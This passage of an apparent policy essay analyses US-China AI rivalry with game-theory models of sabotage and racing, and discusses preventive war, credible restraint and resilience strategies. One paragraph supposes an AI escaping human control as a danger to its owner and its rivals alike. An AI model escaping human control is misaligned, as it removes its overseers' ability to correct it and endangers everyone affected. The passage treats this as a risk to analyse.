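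An example with invented numbers shows what this requires. Suppose both economies grow by 6 per cent if neither country sabotages the other, and by 3 per cent if both do. If only one does, it grows by 7 per cent by taking over its victim's markets, while the victim grows by 1 per cent. Each country grows faster by sabotaging, whether or not the other does, so both sabotage and grow at half the rate they could have had.

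The most doubtful assumption is that a lone saboteur would grow by 7 per cent. If it lost so much trade that it grew by only 5 per cent, it would prefer to cooperate with a cooperative rival, because both would then grow by 6 per cent. It would still choose sabotage if it cared enough about being ahead, because sabotage would hold its rival to 1 per cent. Whether a broad lead provokes sabotage in such a game therefore depends on how much governments value relative position and how much they lose by hurting a trading partner.

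Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Only the last addition, dangers from misuse, uncontrolled AI and proliferation that accumulate over time, helps, because it can give both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. This is more encouraging about superintelligence than about a broad lead, since an AI that escapes human control threatens its owner as well as its owner's rivals, while a well-run robot factory threatens only the rivals.

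Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study racing instead of sabotage. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one reaches AGI first, defined as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The winner receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c to accidents and other dangers.

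The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 5, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Payoffs (country 1, country 2) | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1: baseline | 70, 70 | 53, 77 |
| Country 1: accelerated | 77, 53 | 65, 65 |

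Each country races regardless of what the other does, and both get 65 instead of the 70 they would get if both were cautious. If c is 20, mutual caution becomes stable, because a country whose rival is cautious gets 70 by being cautious too and 62 by racing. But mutual racing also remains stable, because a country whose rival races gets 50 by racing too and 38 by being cautious. To reach the better outcome, each government then has to trust the other to be cautious.

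This dilemma doesn't require a wonder weapon either. A and B can stand for economic benefits alone, since the incentive to race depends on the gap between them. If the follower can copy so well that B rises to 80, the gain from racing shrinks to 4, which is below the original c of 5, so caution becomes stable. Diffusion therefore makes a broad lead safer in this game. The smaller shared danger makes caution harder to sustain. If c is only 1, B has to exceed 95 before caution is stable.

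Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with a probability p in each that AGI does not arrive. In the meantime the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. Suppose each has to commit to one pace until AGI arrives, and call a country's return C if both are cautious and F if it alone accelerates. Caution is then stable when

**((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F**

With the first set of numbers, the expression in square brackets is 7. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the yearly reward for caution has to exceed the reward for racing by about 0.8. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be 7. Modest commercial rewards for caution could therefore be enough when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon.

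Countries that can respond to each other's past choices can also sustain cooperation by threatening to race forever after a rival's first breach. When AGI is far off, this works as long as both countries gain more in the meantime if both are cautious than if both race. But if ordinary AI business rewards speed, as the scale of current investment suggests, the economic payoffs push both countries to race long before anyone is close to a superweapon.

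These games can show which assumptions matter, but not how likely a war is. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards, and that each can only speed up or hold back, so neither can attack the other.

Human players disagreed about how to respond in Two Moonshots, an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* in which participants considered what would happen if China reached AGI before an American firm. Those who took the first-mover advantage most seriously were more willing to consider measures that might help American AI but endanger stability with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter Chinese progress. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether China's advantage would last. The exercise is evidence of how people reason about AGI, but the crisis was hypothetical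 and the players faced no real danger.

### What leaders believe

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten others who cannot tell defence from preparation for attack. AI progress is harder to track than missiles, which can be counted, because much of it lies in code and private data. Kreps therefore favours moving quickly and with enough openness for governments to follow test results and how much computing power is in use. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

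Her historical example partly undercuts her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty, but most of them came after both superpowers had the bomb, so the technology's arrival did not end the uncertainty. Moving faster also makes power shift more abruptly, which raises the risk of preventive war in the bargaining model. In another chapter, Miles Brundage adds that companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also says that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralize its deterrent.

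Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that doubts about AGI could increase pressure for preventive action or discourage governments from taking great risks over a danger they cannot measure. After 1945, wrong estimates of Soviet progress seem to have discouraged American leaders from taking such risks.

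Mueller focuses more on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders believed that American AI would soon make China's missiles useless, that belief would be dangerous even if Fearon were right to doubt it. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do, though he recognizes that Washington has limited influence over what companies say, because they have strong reasons to make large claims to investors.

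Mueller does not think such an attack is likely. China might prefer to let American firms pay for the breakthroughs, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Leaders seldom start wars they know to be very risky, and a major war between great powers is the easiest kind to deter because the losses it would bring are obvious. Mueller worries more about small or covert attacks, where the attacker may hope to escape blame. In a July 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues took a similar view of the wider problem, describing six ways AI could cause the next big war and explaining why it probably would not.

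Burdette and Demelash, as quoted by Clark, argue that the odds of preventive attack are highest if leaders expect "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. A government could hold all these beliefs about automated factories without expecting superintelligence.

Leaders probably do not hold these beliefs for now. Mazarr reports that most accounts of Chinese official opinion describe a gradual competition in which applying and spreading AI matter as much as having the best model. Rivals are also less likely to misjudge a broad lead than a secret training project, because they can check trade figures and satellite images of factories. But this evidence helps them little with forecasting, and states start preventive wars because of what they expect to happen.

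### Promising restraint

Mazarr accepts that the mutual promises in his Resilient Equilibrium are not enough to overcome the distrust between the United States and China, so he adds better intelligence on foreign AI and protection against attack. He believes the nuclear peace in the Cold War really came from the assurance that each side could still retaliate after an attack, and the protection is partly meant to reproduce that assurance.

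Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make believable a promise not to use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could do so easily. One difficulty is that a penalty that looks large today may look small once the country is much stronger. Suppose a government deposits a tenth of its country's annual output abroad and agrees to forfeit the money if it breaks its promise. If the economy doubles every year, the deposit would equal less than 1 per cent of annual output four years later. The other difficulty is that governments change. Chinese leaders might trust the current president but not the next one, or might expect power to make any president more aggressive.

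Patell and Guest are more hopeful that American restraint could prevent an attack when rivals are unsure of the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders see an even chance that AI could give any country decisive superiority, an even chance that the United States would be the country to get it, and an even chance that it would then use it to destroy their state. They would put the overall risk of destruction at one in eight. If American restraint persuades them that the chance of the United States using its superiority this way is only one in four, the overall risk falls to one in sixteen. That could be enough to prevent an attack, even though the promise of restraint is far from fully credible.

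A state with a broad lead could credibly promise not to threaten China's survival while China's nuclear forces could retaliate, but that promise would leave out the more likely uses of the lead, such as pressure over trade or disputed waters. A useful promise would have to cover those uses, so the leader would have to give up something it wanted. However, rivals could watch the leader's conduct from year to year. Mueller notes that rewards work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behaviour. Access to chips or markets meets those conditions better than a single pledge about a future superintelligence.

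Inspectors cannot easily check limits on AI without seeing trade and military secrets, because civilian and military systems are so alike. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military systems to use distinct hardware or carry verifiable marks. This might reassure a rival that a delivery drone had no military use, but it would not reveal how soon the factory could start making armed drones.

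### Riding out an attack

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy depends less on trust. It would protect the American AI industry and counter rivals' AI weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They were inspired by the Cold War measures that made the nuclear rivalry more stable.

In his chapter on averting attacks, Mueller points out that the defender pays most of the cost of protection in advance and that an attacker can target whatever the defender left exposed. Private companies may also refuse to slow their work or duplicate expensive equipment. Mueller still favours many protective measures, because spare data centres and better ways of tracing cyberattacks give their owner little power to attack anyone.

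If a state begins to protect a superintelligence project, rivals may take this as a warning and attack before the defences are ready. This danger is smaller for a broad lead, because a large economy is already hard to cripple and defending it takes away less of its rivals' power to stop it. However, protecting the leader does not make the follower feel safer.

The follower's own preparations could matter more. If it can keep its power grid running through a cyberattack, shoot down cheap drones cheaply and hide its missiles, the leader's extra output gives it less military advantage. Power then shifts less and more slowly, so there is less reason for preventive war. A leader that wanted stability would have to tolerate some of these preparations, even though they would cancel part of an expensive lead. Restraint and resilience support each other here, unlike in a superintelligence race, where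 the follower may have no time to prepare.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that the United States and China are running five separate AI races. A later RAND analysis calls the contest a pentathlon, and its five races include those to dominate the global AI ecosystem and to manage large-scale risks. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl expects the two countries to lead in different fields, with American firms ahead in the most advanced models and computing power, and Chinese firms gaining ground in cheap models and in applying AI to machines and factories. He calls the likely result asymmetric bipolarity.

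If he is right, neither country will have a broad lead, and each will have something to offer in return for the other's restraint. But a split lead may not reassure either government. American leaders may focus mainly on Chinese robots and Chinese leaders on American models, and each side could conclude that waiting favors its rival.
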